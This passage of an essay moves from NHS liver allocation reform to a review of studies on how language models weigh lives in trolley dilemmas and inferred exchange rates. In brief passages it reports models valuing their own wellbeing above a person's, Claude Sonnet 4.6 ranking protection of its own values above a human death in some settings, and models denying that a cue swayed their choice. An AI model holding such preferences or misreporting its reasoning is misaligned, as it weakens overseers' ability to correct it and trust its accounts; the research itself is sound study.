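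- There should be an appeals process, starting immediately, and a tool for calculating scores.
- The design should be simpler and easier to change.

The charity supported these changes but objected that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. It also wanted centres to keep choosing recipients for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors had used that freedom to help patients the score disadvantaged.

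The committee has finished its work. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was moving into implementation under Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letter of 2023, and Lisa Mumford, who heads transplant statistics at NHS Blood and Transplant. In November, the organisation's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) had reported that its statisticians were studying the recommendations' likely effects. The existing scheme remained in force under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect in October.

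If the new measure of need resembled UKELD, the two age groups in the modelling study would have equal priority, because their median severity was the same. But some livers would go to very sick patients who gain fewer years from them. If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same UKELD score, more of them might also die waiting.

The committee will also have to assign numbers to things the old score left out. PSC Support agrees with the draft that doctors have no validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. Someone must still decide how many exception points a diagnosis should get. That decision determines how much higher another patient's risk of dying on the list must be to put them ahead of a person who has spent years too ill to work.

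## How language models trade one person against many

A transplant service sets out how it trades off one patient against another in a formula that anyone can dispute. Nobody writes such a formula into a language model, so researchers try to infer a model's trade-offs by giving it moral dilemmas and counting its answers.

### Two cases with the same numbers

Most of this work uses two cases. In the trolley case, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, from a 1976 paper by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the trolley will stop only if someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path.

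In the trolley problem, diverting the trolley kills one person and saves five, and so does pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. A utilitarian who looks only at the total therefore judges the two acts the same way, but most people would divert the trolley and wouldn't push the man.

The trolley case separates people who think we can decide who dies by counting lives from people who don't, such as Taurek, and from people who refuse to kill anyone at all. The footbridge case keeps the numbers the same but makes the man's body the means of saving the others. Refusal to push him is evidence of a constraint on how we may treat people but, as with Foot's drowning cases, little evidence about whether harms add up.

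### Does reasoning make models more utilitarian?

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put each case 1,000 times to each of two OpenAI models. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, generates intermediate steps first. Each prompt named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or whether to push the person, and requested a yes or no and the number of deaths. In the table, "yes" is the answer that saves the five.

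| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues suggested that logically stronger models might be more susceptible to moral arithmetic because respect for personal rights is harder to put into practice. They acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts.

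Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, varied the prompts. He tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. One variant replaced the name of the dilemma with a full description. Another asked whether it is "morally permissible" to pull the lever or push the person, instead of asking for advice. The table shows how often each model answered yes, out of 100 requests per cell.

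| | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

The trolley result depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o scored low on the original prompt mostly because of refusals and evasions, which made up 69% of its responses. With either of the other wordings, all four models, reasoning or not, answered yes almost every time.

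Himmelreich attributes the refusals to safety training triggered by the request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o stopped refusing in the described version, which changed only how the prompt introduced the case. He also uses GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample to the idea that reasoning produces utilitarian answers, but the model answered "yes" to the trolley question even when he swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

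The footbridge result partly held up. When the prompt described the case, the reasoning models said "yes" 71% and 43% of the time, while the other two never did. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55%, and both said "no" more often than "yes".

Changing the wording also changes what a "yes" means. A utilitarian believes that people must divert the trolley, and someone who calls diverting it permissible hasn't said that. Many committed opponents of utilitarianism would also call it permissible.

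GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 but 14% of the time nine days later, even though the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects that the software around the model, such as its safety filters, had changed.

These comparisons are between models that differ in more than their use of reasoning. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, instead switched reasoning on and off in each of five models, using 100 scenarios and sampling each answer three times. The table shows how often the majority answer changed and how often the model gave its answer a different ethical label, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological".

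| | Verdict changed | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning therefore changed the stated justification more often than the decision. Only DeepSeek's labels shifted mainly towards utilitarianism, by a few percentage points.

The five models' instant answers disagreed in 21 of the scenarios. In those scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more on hard cases, because the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. The amount of reasoning also varied, from an average of 33 tokens (word fragments) per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

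Instructions and training can also change a model's answers, though in experiments by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were responses to harmful requests, revised by another model using a consequentialist rulebook. Even when the harmful requests were all about harassment or all about illegal acts, the trained model agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with deontological ones.

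### Several copies of the same model

Developers increasingly have several models discuss a problem before answering it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared six models working alone with groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Every copy rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good.

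Groups gave higher ratings than single models in personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm the victim directly, as on the footbridge. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 in these dilemmas, but made no significant difference in impersonal ones, such as those where someone flips a switch. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, whose odds rose about fivefold, and smallest for GPT-4.1, whose ratings changed significantly only in groups of three.

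Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. In an earlier study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, this happened because groups gave more weight to consequences. The groups of models instead became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people close to the decision-maker, depending on the model.

The copies in a group were identical, so the effect doesn't come from averaging different opinions. But the groups also had six rounds to reconsider, which may explain some of the effect, rather than being in a group. A fairer control would be a single model that reconsiders its own answer six times. Even so, a hospital that tested one copy of a model and then installed three that talk to each other could get different advice from what it approved.

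### Is there a ranking behind the answers?

If a model weighs harms against each other, we should be able to rank the harms by how much weight it gives them. The ranking has to be transitive, as Norcross assumed in his chain. For example, a model that ranks cruelty as worse than theft, and theft as worse than disloyalty, must also rank cruelty as worse than disloyalty.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this on five models. For each question, the model chose the worse of two wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical cruelty. The wrongs were of seven kinds at six levels of severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers repeatedly.

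In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer in every pair. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Just 13 sets were consistent with the model drawing at random from several rankings.

Reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet averaging all 12 sets for each model made four of the five models seem to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's individual sets.

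Intransitive choices aren't always a mistake, since limited aggregation can lead to them. But no moral theory makes the wrongness of an act depend on whether it comes first or second in a question. The models answered without reasoning, so Wasson and colleagues can't say whether reasoning would have made the models' choices more consistent.

Small additions to a prompt can also change how models choose between groups. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models to save one of two groups, each with one to ten members. They added a short cue favouring one side, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save the young. Cues shifted the share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, while merely repeating the test shifted it by about one point.

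In nearly a fifth of the significant shifts, models moved away from the option the cue favoured. For example, when a DeepSeek model had to choose between five young people and six old ones, it normally saved the six. After a cue in favour of the old, it saved the five young people in six out of eight trials. In a follow-up to such cases, models usually identified the cue correctly but denied that it had affected their choice.

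### How to infer the price of a life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the boldest attempt to measure what models value. Their method has four steps.

1. Show a model two outcomes and make it choose one. Repeat this with the outcomes in both orders.
2. Give each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the numbers predict the choices as well as possible. The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)), where Φ turns a standardised gap into a probability.
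3. For each type of good, such as lives saved in one country, fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities. The curve is U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity and a and b differ between goods.
4. Find the quantities of two goods that have the same utility. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

For example, if two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time.

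The researchers applied the first two steps to 23 models and 500 outcomes. Larger models' choices fitted the formula better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Wasson and colleagues later found more instability. The results may differ because the outcomes here were far more varied and because pooling the two orders can hide that instability.

The exchange rates attracted the most attention. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that a life in Pakistan was worth more than one in China, with both worth more than one in the United States. The same method implied that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more to it than that of a middle-class American. A later rerun on newer models, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, reports that only one valued people roughly equally across race and sex.

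### Unequal weights and equal ones

These results don't prove that models are utilitarian. The models do trade lives at a rate, but a utilitarian sum gives everybody a weight of 1. Suppose a model can save either five Americans or one Japanese person. With equal weights, it would save the five. If each American has a weight of 1 and the Japanese person has a weight of 10, it would save the one, by 10 to 5. Most critics of utilitarianism would object to the second choice for the same reason as utilitarians, that it depends on nationality. The problem is the weights, and removing the addition wouldn't fix it, because a model that compared people only in pairs could still rank every Japanese claim above every American one.

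Unlike an ordinary sum, the fitted curve also gives less value to each additional life saved. It is logarithmic, so the second life adds about 70 times as much as the hundred-and-first. This differs from prioritarianism, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. The hundred-and-first person counts for less only because a hundred others are already being saved.

Linear and logarithmic utility can rank gambles differently. Suppose one option saves 150 people for certain, and another has an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000. The gamble saves 505 people on average, so someone who maximises the average number of lives saved prefers it. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is only as good as saving 100 people for certain, because the average of ln 10 and ln 1,000 is ln 100, so the option that saves 150 is better.

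Because of the curve, a single exchange rate can also mislead. Suppose U is ln N for lives in one country and 0.5 ln N + 2.3 for lives in another. One life in the second country then equals about ten in the first, but a hundred lives in the second equal only about a hundred in the first. The bias disappears at that scale and reverses beyond it. The exchange rate is constant only if the two curves have the same slope in ln N.

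### Whether the exchange rates are real

Critics first questioned the prompt's wording. It asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer but doesn't specify what happens to the people in the other option, so a model might assume they are fine. One critic rewrote the question so that each option specified who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o had valued one atheist's life at 5.9 Christian lives, and with the new wording this fell to 1.4. The researchers replied that they meant models to judge each outcome against an assumed baseline, not to treat the two as exclusive. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but it doesn't show that a model would let ten people die to save one.

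In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned the use of forced choices. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose the midpoint every time. When they removed the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

This shows that forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference it would not otherwise express. It is less clear that this effect explains an exchange rate of ten to one. If a model only broke ties in Japan's favour, it would still save two Americans rather than one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their result can't rule out a larger bias. Mazeika and colleagues had also pointed out that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

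Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the exchange rates hold when the task changes. They gave five models the same choices in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between any two settings, where 1 means an identical order. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of nearly two.

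Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices sometimes ranked preventing changes to its own values above preventing one person's death, depending on the setting. When it was writing a school essay, this happened for deaths in six of seven world regions. In the video script it happened for two regions, and in the other settings for none.

The inferred utilities may not guide what models do, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when the work is linked to an outcome with a high inferred utility, such as saving lives in a favoured country. It found no such effect in blind comparisons of 8,400 pairs of outputs. The outcomes in each pair were 2.18 units of utility apart on average, so small gaps in utility don't seem to explain the result.

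The broad finding that larger models rank very different outcomes consistently has therefore held up better than the specific exchange rates. Hospitals and charities still have reason to worry about the rates, because a bias that appears only in some settings is harder to catch in testing and might appear in the setting where they use the model.

### Comparing models with people

The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human choices about whom a driverless car should spare, offers a different standard. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave the same kind of dilemma to 75 versions of language models. A model ten times as large was only about 21% closer to the average human pattern.

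The human participants favoured larger groups, but they also favoured the young over the old and pedestrians who obeyed the law over those who didn't. A model that matched them perfectly would give people unequal weights, so matching human choices more closely does not necessarily make a model more utilitarian.

On group size alone, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that most models in the GPT-4o family favoured the larger group about as strongly as people did. The exception was o1-mini, which chose the larger group almost every time. It also answered yes to nearly every trolley question from Pfeffer and colleagues, so those answers may reflect o1-mini's own tendencies more than those of reasoning models in general.

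We also can't assume that a utilitarian answer comes from utilitarian reasoning. *On the Wrong Track*, a critique of research on human moral psychology, points out that nearly everyone who would push the man off the footbridge makes non-utilitarian judgments in other cases. People's willingness to sacrifice someone can even be associated with selfish attitudes rather than equal concern for all. A model might answer "yes" only because that was the most common answer in the text it learned from.

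### What people think of utilitarian machines

Moral advice from language models can affect the people who receive it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an experiment that used ChatGPT's answers on people facing trolley dilemmas. The researchers collected six answers in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The questions differed only in wording, but three answers argued for sacrificing one person to save five and three argued against. Pfeffer and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiment, think it suggests that such advice can influence users without their noticing.

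People may not want utilitarian advice, though. In 2025, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett published four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected machines to be more utilitarian than people. Even participants who agreed with a machine's advice expected to disagree with the machine more often in future than with a human adviser.

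Pfeffer and colleagues cite other experiments in which people considered a utilitarian choice more acceptable from a robot than from a human. These results are compatible, because a person might forgive a rescue robot for diverting the trolley, or even expect it to, without wanting its advice on how to treat a friend.

In a 2023 study, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game. Some group members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The assistant could either maximise the group's total harvest by helping those who already had the most trees, or help the worst-off. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, as in Rawls's thought experiment, and others chose after finding out.

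Across five studies with 2,508 participants, those who didn't know their position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off, to cite fairness as their reason, and to keep to their choice after learning where they stood. This is evidence against building assistants that maximise an unweighted total, but not against adding in general, because an assistant that maximised a prioritarian sum could also help the person with the sparsest field.

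### Why lives against lives are not enough

We can't determine from any of these experiments whether a model's answers fit full or limited aggregation. Both views imply that we should save five people from death rather than one, and so does pairwise comparison if numbers can break ties. The theories give different answers only when the harms differ in size. The table shows what each recommends in rescue cases, where nobody has to kill anyone.

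| | One death or five deaths | One death or a million cases of paraplegia | One death or enough mild headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taurek's view | either, perhaps by a coin toss | prevent the death, or choose freely | prevent the death, or choose freely |
| Pairwise comparison with a tie-break | prevent the five deaths | prevent the death | prevent the death |
| Limited aggregation | prevent the five deaths | prevent the paraplegia | prevent the death |
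| Full aggregation | prevent the five deaths | prevent the paraplegia | prevent the headaches |

Kneer and Viehoff asked people questions like those in the last two columns, but the experiments on models don't include them. The method of Mazeika and colleagues can't answer these questions for models by itself, because its curve rises without limit. If the utility of preventing N headaches were 0.1 ln N − 1 and that of preventing a death were 2, about ten trillion headaches would outweigh the death. With any upward slope, some number of headaches would outweigh the death, so the curve assumes full aggregation and can't provide evidence for it.

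A better test could use a chain of harms like Norcross's. The chain would have seven harms, such as death, paraplegia, the loss of a hand, a broken leg, a week of migraine, a day of migraine and an hour's mild headache. For each adjacent pair, the researcher would ask the model how many cases of the lesser harm would have to be prevented to justify leaving one person to suffer the greater. The possible answers would be increasing powers of ten and "no number".

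Suppose the model answers "ten" at all six steps. If it adds up harms, a million headaches should then outweigh a death. The researcher now asks it to choose between preventing one death and preventing a billion headaches, a thousand times more than its earlier answers require. Full aggregation predicts that it will prevent the headaches. Limited aggregation predicts that it will accept the steps but still prevent the death. Under pairwise comparison, it would have answered "no number" from the start. The researcher calculates the threshold from the model's own answers because otherwise a choice to prevent the death might only mean that the threshold is above a billion.

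Each option in the test should specify what happens to everyone on both sides, and the model should be free to call the options equally good. The researcher should vary the order, wording, task and date, since each has changed the results of earlier experiments. A control question, such as whether to prevent a million headaches or a billion, would show whether the model takes account of large numbers at all.

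Even a clear result might not show how a model makes decisions. People often write that no convenience is worth a human life, and a model might repeat this without applying it. The researcher should therefore also ask the model to write a program that divides a hospital's budget, then run the program on the same harms. The program might add up all the harms, so that enough headaches outweigh a death, even if the model rejected that trade when asked directly.
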